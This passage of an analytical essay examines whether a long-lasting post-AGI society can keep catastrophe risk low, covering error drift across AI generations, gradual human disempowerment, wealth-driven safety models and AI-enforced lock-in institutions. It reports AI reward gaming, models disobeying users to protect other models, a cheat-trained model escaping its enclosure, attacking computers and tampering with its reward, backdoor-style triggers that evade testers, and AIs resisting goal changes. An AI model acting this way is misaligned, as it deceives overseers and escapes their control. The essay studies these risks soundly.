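next error = *g* × present error + *d*

If *d* is one unit and the first generation starts with no error, the total develops as follows.

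| Factor *g* | After 10 handovers | After 50 | After 100 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 (each generation corrects a tenth of what it inherits) | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 (inherited errors stay as they are) | 10 | 50 | 100 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 (inherited errors grow by a tenth) | 16 | 1,164 | 138,000 | Grows ever faster |

Lasting stability requires *g* to stay below 1. The error then settles at *d*/(1 − *g*), however many generations follow. After ten handovers the three chains still look fairly similar, so a society could not tell from a good record over the first few generations which kind of chain it had.

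*It's 2030* makes a related argument. It treats AI improvement as continuous and considers misalignment unlikely to stay exactly constant, so it expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink. In its view, developers can make misalignment shrink through effort and investment, without new discoveries. But the argument leaves out a possibility shown in the table, where *g* is 0.9 and the error settles at a constant level without any fine tuning, because new mistakes balance the corrections. A stable society could live with imperfect AI as long as that level was tolerable.

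It would also need a margin, because real errors vary in size. If the error in a corrected chain is normally distributed and the limit of what society can tolerate is four standard deviations from the average, about one generation in 16,000 will go beyond that limit. At six standard deviations, about one in 500 million will, so correction greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

Whether *g* is below 1 depends largely on what each generation is compared with. If testers check a new system only against the one before it, they can catch new errors but not inherited ones. Correcting inherited errors requires a standard outside the chain of systems. People who can still judge the AI's conduct are one such standard, and a stored record of its original values might be another. The standard fails if it drifts too, for instance because people have learned their own values from the AI.

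Errors would grow if an AI with slightly wrong values were also a worse judge of its successor. Anthropic's case studies of misbehaviour offer small signs of how this could happen, including models that disobeyed a user in order to protect another model or shape an evaluation. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. *It's 2030* describes today's failures as "bounded misalignment": a model may do its task badly or too eagerly, but it doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. As long as that holds, one AI can usefully check another, because the two have no shared agenda to protect.

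Anthropic has corrected some problems in its own training but has also fallen behind in checking for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model had begun to game its reward. By spring, Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises for problems. Some faulty exercises still got through, in some cases because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed an automated warning.

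Anthropic also tested what uncorrected faults can do by training a model on 80 exercises it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and in simulations it was also willing to do much more serious harm. It broke out of its enclosure, attacked other organisations' computers and tampered with its own reward function. People oversaw the training and could discard the model, but three centuries after AGI, other AIs might be doing most of the oversight.

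More capable successors raise a further problem, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes mathematically. Suppose the value that a system's goal assigns to any possible plan is wrong by at most ε. A system that pursues this goal perfectly then does at most 2ε worse than the best plan available, because the goal can overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best one by ε. This guarantee requires the limit to hold for every plan, but testers can check only some, and a more capable system will find others that nobody thought of checking. Making an exact copy of an AI is therefore much safer than replacing it with a more capable one.

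### Competition between fairly friendly AIs

Careful handovers might not be enough if less careful systems grow faster. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an online essay, explores this worry under assumptions more hopeful than its author's own. In its scenario, AI improves smoothly, early experiments are informative, and the first superintelligences are somewhat kind. Defensive systems stop most dangerous outbreaks, and Earth starts out as a protected zone. But nobody has solved alignment well enough to trust much more capable systems, and no single authority is in charge.

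The author still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, or lose their humanity sooner than they wished, and considers 80 years unrealistically long. The reasoning is evolutionary. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter, and at least one lineage will be "grabby", spreading quickly, taking whatever resources it can and passing these traits on to its copies. Everyone can prosper while the solar system still has unclaimed matter. Once that runs out, the grabbiest lineages will own the most, and caring for slow, weak humans will use resources without benefiting them. The economist Robin Hanson, whose arguments the essay draws on, calls the present a "dream time" because wealth has grown faster than population and people can afford to be generous.

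How soon this would happen depends on how much faster the grabby lineage grows. If it starts with a millionth as many resources as everyone else, it would have to gain on them by about 19 percent a year to catch up in 80 years, or quadruple its relative size every year to catch up in ten. With an advantage of 1 percent a year, it would take nearly 1,400 years. The author expects rapid change because digital minds might run hundreds or thousands of times faster than human ones, but even slow change would seriously threaten a utopia meant to last millennia.

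The essay concludes that somebody has to build a permanent safeguard early, while systems that care about anything worth preserving are still dominant. The safeguard would need enough power to stop every grabby replicator and enough judgement to leave harmless novelty alone. The author accepts that superintelligences would probably see the danger and might agree to build one, but worries that they would wait too long, since even a year could contain many generations of digital minds.

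Several commenters challenge different steps of the argument. One imagines a person in 1712 who sees the first industrial steam engines and tries to plan a permanently good future. The commenter argues that nobody then could have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet, and that a grand plan would probably have done harm. This commenter prefers to muddle through, partly because an all-powerful safeguard could become an inescapable tyranny. The author grants that people might reach good safeguards by muddling through, but maintains that they will eventually need them.

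Another reader notes that AIs might turn out to be aligned even if nobody finds a solution that justifies confidence in advance. The author does not dispute this, and it is a large exception because the essay's conclusion assumes that the AIs are only partly friendly. A third reader points out that if people can defend a region of space against any attacker, those outgrown by faster systems would lose most of the universe but keep their lives. The author expects that no defence would hold for long against an opponent with the resources of whole galaxies. Neither side has much evidence, since the answer depends on weapons that nobody has invented.

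Some readers think the essay is too optimistic. One argues that things could go badly even without evolution, because the people who control powerful AI could mistreat everyone else, as colonial empires did. Another replies, in effect, that these rulers would be so rich that keeping powerless people alive would cost them almost nothing, and hopes that any agreement among the rulers would require them to do so. That would prevent extinction but leave most people dependent on the goodwill of a few.

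The essay's weakest step is the claim that one grabby lineage is enough. A newcomer with a millionth of the world's resources succeeds only if the established systems cannot stop it. If they inspect new systems and restrain dangerous ones, the newcomer is another attempt in the containment model, and the hazard rate depends on how often restraint fails. The argument is much stronger against a decentralised world with no common enforcement, and authors who imagine many independent communities coexisting need to answer it.

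### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their bargaining power.

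Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. These effects reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

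Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because no single year would look like a disaster. If competition removed 1 percent of people's remaining influence each year, they would keep 37 percent of it after a century and 0.7 percent after five centuries. The arithmetic is the same as for a constant hazard rate, but here the 1 percent is a certain loss of influence rather than a chance of losing all of it, so no world could escape by luck.

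The decline could begin before AI acts alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants change the values expressed in a team's work, and these teams still outperform people working without AI, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines the political result in about 2049, when elections continue but representatives mostly approve what optimisation systems recommend.

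Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that their governments have little incentive to look after citizens because they do not rely on taxing citizens' work. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty goes too far, since both countries are fairly prosperous. Their citizens do have little political power, so they better illustrate relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to create protections early, while governments still need their citizens.

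Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They show societies moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but people have often organised against technologies they feared. He expects the prospect of powerful AI to provoke major conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and this conflict could redirect or reverse the trend.

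Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth decline over centuries is less likely, but people would have to resist while resistance could still work. Strikes are effective when employers need workers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. Automation could remove both sources of leverage. The conflict he predicts might also be dangerous in itself and could end with one group in permanent control.

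Delegating decisions to AI becomes an ending event only when people have no realistic way to take back control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a legal right to withdraw is of little use once nobody has the knowledge or organisation to manage without the system. A society could guard against this by regularly running some essential services without AI and keeping enough people trained to do so. That would cost money every year, and competition would favour societies that stopped paying.

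Some utopias begin after humans have already lost power to AI. In Banks's novels, AI Minds run the Culture's ships and habitats and make most of the large decisions, while the humans enjoy themselves. By Kulveit and colleagues' standard, the Culture may already have had its catastrophe. If the world Banks depicts is the baseline, nothing has gone wrong, since its people no longer have that power to lose. But if the Minds' values drifted over nine thousand years of building new Minds, the humans could do very little about it.

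## Whether wealth and mature technology drive risk towards zero

Some researchers expect the hazard rate to fall as a by-product of progress, because better tools will make safety cheap and richer people will buy more of it. If they are right, a society would not need so many separate defences against war, accidents, rogue AI and the slow loss of human influence. That would help, because a society that had to design a defence against each would probably overlook something. An author could also leave the safeguards out of a utopia without making its long peace implausible.

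### Shulman's list and the end of invention

The broadest case comes from Carl Shulman, who also objected to treating the hazard rate as constant. In a 2022 comment that Pablo quotes in a forum entry on the time of perils, Shulman wrote that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He gave seven reasons:

- Wealth and technology make people immune to natural disasters.
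- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation, installed everywhere, stop dangerous diseases.
- Advanced technology lets neutral countries live through a nuclear winter, the cold and darkness after smoke from burning cities blocks the sun.
- Cheap local production shortens supply chains, so industry can regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space limit the damage from any local disaster.
- Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI.
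- Technology makes stable policies possible, such as AI police who enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. The world will probably bounce around until it reaches some stable condition.

Immunity to natural disasters would barely change the total risk, because those disasters contribute so little to it. Protection against disease would matter much more, and it is plausible because a good air filter or steriliser can stop even a new pathogen. Local production and the ability to survive a nuclear winter would mainly help with recovery, which can lower the hazard rate even if it prevents no wars. But workshops that can make almost anything anywhere could also make weapons in secret.

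The two reasons about AI are different because they assume that somebody has already solved the difficult problem of designing AI systems that stay aligned and institutions that use them well. The world might also settle into a stable but bad condition, such as a permanent tyranny. Suppose an unsettled world has a 20 percent chance each century of reaching a permanently good order and a 10 percent chance of an ending event. It will almost certainly settle eventually, but has only a two-in-three chance of settling well.

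Technological maturity offers another route to safety. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, a few of which destroy the civilization that draws them. A civilization that has developed nearly everything possible has few balls left to draw. If it had 1,000 dangerous draws left, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, it would face a total risk of about 10 percent, and no further risk from new inventions after that.

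Dangerous technologies that have already been invented remain, however. Readers argued about this in 2019, when Leopold Aschenbrenner posted an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. One suggested that if growth stopped, the hazard rate would drop to near zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Another answered that nuclear war and climate change would still threaten people, and the first reader conceded that "near zero" might have been too strong. Months later, a defender of the model added that most current risk probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. If the current rate were 1 percent a century, halting research might lower it only to about 0.8 percent.

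The first reader also said that a halt would be more worrying if it came after the invention of something dangerous. A mature civilization has, by definition, invented nearly every dangerous thing it can. Maturity therefore ends the transition risk from new inventions, but it makes a society safe only if the best possible defences beat the best possible weapons, and nobody knows whether they do.

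### How growing wealth could buy safety

Even a society with excellent defences has to choose to pay for them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect that it will. In their policy model, technology raises the hazard rate and people can lower it by giving up some consumption:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here δ is the hazard rate, and A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of this. The rest goes on safety, either as spending (such as on watching for new diseases) or as income they lose by banning profitable but risky activities. A 1 percent rise in A raises the hazard rate by about α percent if x stays the same, and a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about β percent if A stays the same. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard rate.

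Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and technology doubles. If people keep consuming everything they can, the hazard doubles too. If they instead hold consumption at its old level, nobody is worse off than before and x halves. This cuts the doubled hazard to a quarter, leaving it at half its original level.

Richer people have two reasons to accept such a bargain. An extra bit of consumption is worth less to them, and they have a better future to lose. A planner who weighs consumption against safety will cut back until the last 1 percent of consumption is worth exactly the risk it adds:

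C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

C is consumption, which equals A · x, and v is the value of civilization's future. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, as it was for the very rich leader who would still risk death for another fortune. When γ is above 1, the value of consumption levels off as consumption grows.

| γ | Value of the future as people grow richer | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of lasting forever |
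| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | Grows exponentially | Settles at a level above zero | None |
| Exactly 1 | Grows ever more slowly in percentage terms | Falls in proportion to 1/t | None |
| Above 1 | Levels off | Falls by a steady percentage each year | Above zero |

When γ is above 1, the left side of the equation shrinks as people get richer while v approaches a limit, so the hazard must shrink too. At γ = 1.5, a hundredfold rise in consumption eventually cuts the hazard tenfold. When γ is below 1, the appeal of further consumption grows as fast as the value of the future, and people never become cautious enough to drive the hazard towards zero.

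Most estimates by economists put γ above 1, but they come largely from how people handle their own money and work. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that it is unclear whether the same number describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They add that a few political leaders or company heads may make the decision for everyone, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks.

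Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and a planner's discount rate and technology growth rate of 2 percent a year each. They start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and choose the other settings so that the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year. Solving their equations for later dates gives roughly the following path.

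| Years from now | Hazard rate | Share of possible consumption that people consume | Consumption compared with today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% a year | 100% | 1 |
| 25 | 0.18% | 100% | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 0.12% | 39% | 2.9 times |
| 200 | 0.08% | 11% | 6 times |
| 500 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 66 times |

Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that grows and then shrinks as a country gets richer. Starting from today, the simulated civilization has about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself, even though the planner cares little about the distant future.

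This mechanism is less comforting for a utopia, because more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, during the long decline, and the hazard a century from now is still higher than today's. The chance of getting through the next 500 years is about 69 percent. By then people live 66 times as well as they do now, even though they give up 99.7 percent of what they could have. An author who relies on this mechanism should show a society that spends nearly everything on safety and is still very rich, which hardly any published utopia does.

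The simulated planner also spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this unappealing, and note that a small change to the formula would start safety spending earlier without affecting the long-run result.

### Where the mechanism breaks

If technology makes the world more dangerous faster than restraint can make it safer (α > β), wealth does not help. With α = 2 and β = 1.5, for example, doubling technology while holding consumption steady raises the hazard by 41 percent. People could keep the hazard down only by consuming less and less, which would itself amount to destroying civilization. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, but they have no measurement to show that it is.

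The mechanism also requires safety to respond to technology. In their example where technology grows as (1+t)^k, safety instead improves on a fixed schedule. If t is in centuries and the hazard starts at 0.1 per century, slow growth (k = 0.5) gives an 87 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. Faster growth (k = 1.5) lowers the chance of lasting 1,000 years to 63 percent, of lasting 10,000 years to 16 percent, and of lasting forever to zero.

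That example may describe a post-AGI world well. If AI speeds up invention while laws and treaties still change at the pace of human politics, safety will follow something like a fixed schedule. If AI speeds up changes to laws and treaties too, the policy model fits better.

The argument from wealth also conflicts with the argument from maturity. In the policy model, the hazard falls only while technology keeps growing. If the simulated civilization reached maturity 500 years from now, its hazard would stay at about 1 in 4,600 a year, and it would have a 12 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Even slowing growth may not be enough. With the simulation's settings, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for civilization to have any chance of lasting forever. But growth of 2 percent a year would multiply possible consumption several hundred million times in a thousand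 years, which may well be physically impossible. In a mature society, something other than growth would have to keep lowering the risk.

Shulman doubts that wealth is what matters. In a comment on the early draft, quoted in another copy of the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered. That fear does not fade as consumption rises, because a richer country has more to lose to an invader as well as in a global catastrophe. The policy model omits the threat of invasion because it assumes a single planner.

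In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years would lower it by about as much. A ten-year pause would make up for that loss if people used it to cut the later risk by 3 percent. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the newest version of the paper, nevertheless concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger.

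Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful than 2PM. They say their work is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes their imagined society safer. In the abstract of the newest version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, there is a limit to how fast a cautious society should grow.

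### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks why people who think risk is high today expect it to fall. They usually attribute today's high risk to destructive new technology. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who predicts a fall needs to explain what will reverse the trend.

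Whatever lowers the risk also has to do so quickly. Thorstad uses a risk of 20 percent per century to illustrate the pessimists' view. At that rate, humanity has a 64 percent chance of getting through a dangerous period of two centuries, but only an 11 percent chance if the period lasts ten centuries.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains what this wisdom is, why we should expect it, or how it would lower the risk by so much. Ord lists virtues that humanity as a whole might acquire, and Thorstad examines patience and unity. A patient government would make large sacrifices for people in the distant future, but Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

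Thorstad argues that uniting the world would make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to whoever decides, because many countries already contain at least 5 percent of humanity. (Only India and China are that large, so the factor would be bigger for every other country.) He considers a twentyfold increase far too small. In the policy model, though, if the simulated planner counted only a twentieth of the world's loss from a catastrophe, safety spending would start about a century later, the hazard would peak above 1 percent a year, and humanity's chance of lasting forever would fall from 65 percent to below 5 percent. Unity may therefore matter more than Thorstad allows, although he is right that nobody has shown it is coming.

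Thorstad calls the argument from wealth probably the best one for the time of perils hypothesis. He criticises an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, where risk depends on how much people consume and how much safety they produce. Thorstad objects that the dangers pessimists fear most, engineered disease and rogue AI, come from technology rather than consumption, so consuming less would do little to reduce them.

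Thorstad also doubts that moving workers and researchers into safety would always help. Full protection from asteroids, for instance, would require technology to deflect them, but Ord and others oppose developing it because somebody could use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Finally, Thorstad doubts that societies will spend as wisely as the model's planner. Every country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone, and politicians facing an upcoming election have little reason to think about future centuries.

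Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their revised model is robust to his criticism. They answer the first objection well, since technology now raises the hazard directly and the rise-and-fall pattern remains. The asteroid example is harder for them to answer because they assume that giving up consumption always produces enough safety, and safety research that creates new dangers would make β smaller, perhaps smaller than α. They largely concede the objection about wise spending. They say their policy conclusions depend on societies eventually giving safety its proper weight, and they cite work in which Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that present policy is far from doing so.

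Finally, Thorstad criticizes the hope that settling space will make humanity safe, which he thinks would happen too slowly to help against the main dangers. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under one authority able to manage its risks. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but it leaves his critique incomplete for worlds after AGI, because he does not examine the kind of reasons Shulman gives in his two points about AI.

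Thorstad also sets a higher standard than most utopias need, because he asks whether preventing extinction has astronomical value, which depends on an enormously long future. *Summary*, Harris's short account of the argument, describes the required drop as a fall to less than 1 percent per century. A utopia with a risk of about 2 percent per century would have a 90 percent chance of lasting 500 years. Reaching that level would take a tenfold fall from the pessimists' 20 percent, which is easier to believe than a fall of a thousandfold or more.

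Trammell and Aschenbrenner share some of his dissatisfaction, remarking in slides for a 2025 talk that people have defended the time of perils hypothesis "surprisingly little" considering its importance. Their model shows that the hypothesis can follow from ordinary economic behaviour, but not that the real hazard rate behaves this way.

### Growth under an AI that ignores the danger

After AGI, the planner might be an AI. Growiec and Prettner imagine an economy that AI runs without human control. In one of their scenarios, the AI aims to make people well off but never spends anything on safety, because its values became fixed before anyone discovered that growth was creating a danger. That danger might be pollution, weapons or the psychological effect of having nothing useful to do.

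In one model, the hazard rate is ε · ln(C), where C is consumption and ε sets the strength of the link. This is a cautious assumption, because consumption has to be squared for the hazard to double. But if consumption starts at 1, the subsistence level, and grows at a steady rate g, the hazard after t years is ε · g · t. Because the hazard rises forever, extinction is eventually certain, and humanity survives for √(π/(2εg)) years on average.

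With ε at 0.0001 and growth of 5 percent a year, the average survival time is about 560 years, and the chance of lasting 500 years is 54 percent. With growth of 30 percent a year, which Growiec and Prettner consider possible once AI can do all the work, the average falls to about 230 years and the chance to 2 percent. Faster growth is harmful here because the AI spends none of the wealth on reducing the danger.

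Growiec and Prettner also model a hazard rate that rises with consumption up to a ceiling. They calculate the highest ceiling that a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for growth of 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, that ceiling is about 1 in 11,400 a year, and a world facing that risk every year has a 96 percent chance of lasting 500 years. With γ at 1, the ceiling is 1.7 percent a year, which leaves almost no chance of lasting that long.

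The ceiling makes a large difference to a utopia that lasts for centuries, but extinction is still certain eventually. At the lower ceiling, it takes about 11,400 years on average.

These results depend mostly on the assumption that the AI never spends on safety. An AI that wanted people to prosper would have a strong reason to keep them alive, so it would neglect safety only if it couldn't revise its goals even after the danger became obvious. If it could revise them, Growiec and Prettner expect it to spend on safety, and risk to rise and then fall as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Both pairs of economists therefore agree that wealth alone does not lower the risk. Someone with power over the economy has to notice the danger and want to pay for protection.

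### Observations that would favour each side

The clearest test of the wealth argument is whether societies give up a growing share of their income for safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this has already begun. They cite research suggesting that the idea of humanity destroying itself hardly existed 300 years ago, and Ord's estimate that by 2020 people were spending about $100 million a year specifically on preventing existential catastrophe. They consider that figure far too low because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work on smaller disasters. If AI multiplied incomes tenfold and the share given up for safety stayed the same, their explanation would be hard to defend.

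Climate change gives mixed evidence on whether wealth drives risk towards zero. Thorstad says most people accept that growing wealth will not prevent irresponsible levels of environmental damage, though it may well prevent the most extreme warming. A similar response to engineered disease or AI would lower the hazard rate but might leave it too high for a society meant to last a thousand years.

People could test several of Shulman's reasons without waiting for a catastrophe. They could check whether a city's detectors and filters stop a harmless test microbe that its defenders have never seen, whether a neutral country can feed itself through a year without much sunlight, and whether a region cut off from trade can rebuild its own factories. Repeated success would support him. If the cost of creating a new disease fell faster than the cost of stopping one, that would be strong evidence against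 him.

Shulman's objection to the wealth model would be weaker if two rich powers dismantled dangerous weapons while still fearing each other, and stronger if they built more as they grew richer. A slowdown in the discovery of new weapons would support the argument from maturity only if old arsenals were also shrinking.

In Growiec and Prettner's scenario, the hazard depends on how AI systems respond when people learn something new about the harm growth is causing. If systems that run large parts of the economy readily accept a change of goals, even one that makes them produce less, the hazard can rise and then fall. If they resist, the hazard rises with each year of growth.

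## AI institutions designed to last for centuries

In Growiec and Prettner's scenario, the danger came from an AI that could not change its goals. Other researchers think the same resistance to change could improve safety. If an AI institution kept enforcing a ban on civilization-ending weapons whatever happened, the ban could last as long as the institution did.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine such institutions in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AGI would let people preserve almost any set of values without loss and build an institution that competently pursues those values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The values might be democratic government, reverence for a particular religion or the wishes of a particular group. They focus on whether people could build such an institution and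 say much less about whether anyone will.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution can have only about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of failing each year. The empires in Arbesman's study collapsed at a rate of about 1 in 220 a year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not think this history is strong evidence against long-lasting AI institutions, because the usual causes of collapse could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies like those that ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Aligned AI systems would not join a coup, as soldiers and police sometimes do. An AI also need not die and leave power to a successor who wants different things. Leaders' deaths may matter less than they seem to, though, because in an analysis by Anders Sandberg that the three cite, ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

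### How the institution would work

The founders would first have to record what they want in enough detail to settle cases they never imagined. A written constitution leaves gaps, and later generations can't ask its writers to fill them, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never saw. The founders could instead store an AI that had spent a long time learning how they would decide difficult cases.

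Because that mind is a digital file, error correction can protect it. The simplest method keeps several copies of each bit and uses the most common value. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. A majority of three copies is then wrong about once in 330,000 checks, and a majority of seven about once in 29 billion. The institution can protect its calculations similarly by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The extra computation is manageable, since a calculation of *w* steps needs roughly *w* × log(*w*) steps with this protection.

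Error correction inside a computer is useless if a meteor hits it, so the institution would also keep copies far apart and replace any it lost. If it kept copies in ten vaults, each with a 1 percent chance of destruction every year, and rebuilt the lost ones annually, independent accidents would almost never destroy all ten in the same year. If nobody rebuilt them, the chance that at least one vault survived 500 years would be only 6 percent.

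An AI that runs an institution has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values even if its original file is perfectly preserved. Handovers between generations of AI might also change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest reloading the original AI for important decisions. It would know nothing about the intervening centuries, so somebody would have to brief it, and the briefing could influence its decision. To limit this, the institution could start many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss how to brief the others. If the decision depended on the order, that would be a warning sign.

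AIs that had learned less, and so had less opportunity to drift, would supervise the AIs that do the daily work. The institution would often reset the workers to a tested state, put them through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations. Testing could still miss an AI that behaved well until it saw something that its testers could not produce but that it could recognise, such as the factors of a particular enormous number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AI more closely whenever it encounters such an input, and using tools that reveal its intentions.

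Copies may still drift in random directions. To counter this, the institution could have many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, and then follow the majority.

Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, it could assign each person a loyal AI to watch them all the time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost some $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost would fall below 1 percent of 2022 output in about four decades.

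They doubt the institution would need to go so far. It might only have to control powerful weapons and unauthorised space travel, and possibly the spread of some ideas. They add that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

### How much depends on dominance

The argument about rivals assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. That assumption also makes the other steps easier. Unlike an institution with strong rivals, a dominant one could safely ban AIs that were more capable but less reliable, so its own would not have to compete with them. It could also safely use slow and expensive alignment methods, which would need to work only for AI of about human ability.

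Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and resisting rivals are solid. They are less sure that AI values would stay stable, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could avoid many new problems by giving up growth and invention. The static utopias discussed earlier would suit such an institution well.

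In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks a single dominant country or alliance is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. That country or alliance could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and build every military and police AI to obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check later versions. MacAskill compares this to Americans asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

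The same power could also enforce a tyranny. MacAskill thinks people who become global dictators are more likely than the average person to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Establishing a dominant guardian is therefore a serious transition risk, even if the guardian would be very reliable afterwards.

### AI-enforced treaties

Countries might get some of the same protection without a single ruler. MacAskill suggests that two rival powers could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to uphold it. Each would need to verify that the other had done so, which would require much better methods of reading an AI's goals from its internal structure. Both sides could gain by avoiding a war.

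Two countries may both prefer peace and still fight, however wealthy they are, because neither trusts the other to keep a promise once the balance of power shifts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the parties could jointly design an AI that represents their compromise and give it the means to enforce that compromise later, so that neither would have to rely on the other's good intentions.

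Both countries would still have to rely on inspection, because one that hid a few thousand disloyal machines, or planted a flaw in the jointly designed AI, could win everything at once. The treaty also gives both armies a common component, so a single fault could disable both or turn both against their owners. A treaty that covered only the most dangerous weapons and left the rest of each army independent would prevent fewer wars but limit that damage.

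### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution that can't last a million years when it begins may become able to later. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

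The odds of lasting depend on how the chance of failure changes from stage to stage. If the leaders have a 95 percent chance of getting through each stage, they have a 74 percent chance of getting through six, which cover 630 years, and a 42 percent chance of getting through seventeen, which cover 1.3 million years. Their chance of lasting forever is zero, because the risk at each stage never shrinks, even though the stages keep doubling in length and the yearly risk falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. If the risk instead starts at 5 percent and halves at each stage, the chance of lasting forever is about 90 percent.

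The same process could also preserve good institutions. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have set the long-term future on a liberal course, if the country leads in superintelligence and builds its principles into AI institutions. The prospect of such lasting influence is also why he expects people to try to entrench their power. People who hold power usually want to keep it, and what helps them keep it a little longer often helps them keep it much longer.

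### When the judges share a flaw

Majority voting is very effective against independent mistakes. If five judges each err independently in 1 percent of cases, the majority will be wrong in about one case in 100,000. But if a flaw also misleads all five judges in one case in 1,000, the majority will be wrong about 100 times as often.

| Number of judges | Wrong majority, independent mistakes only | Wrong majority with the shared flaw |
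| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

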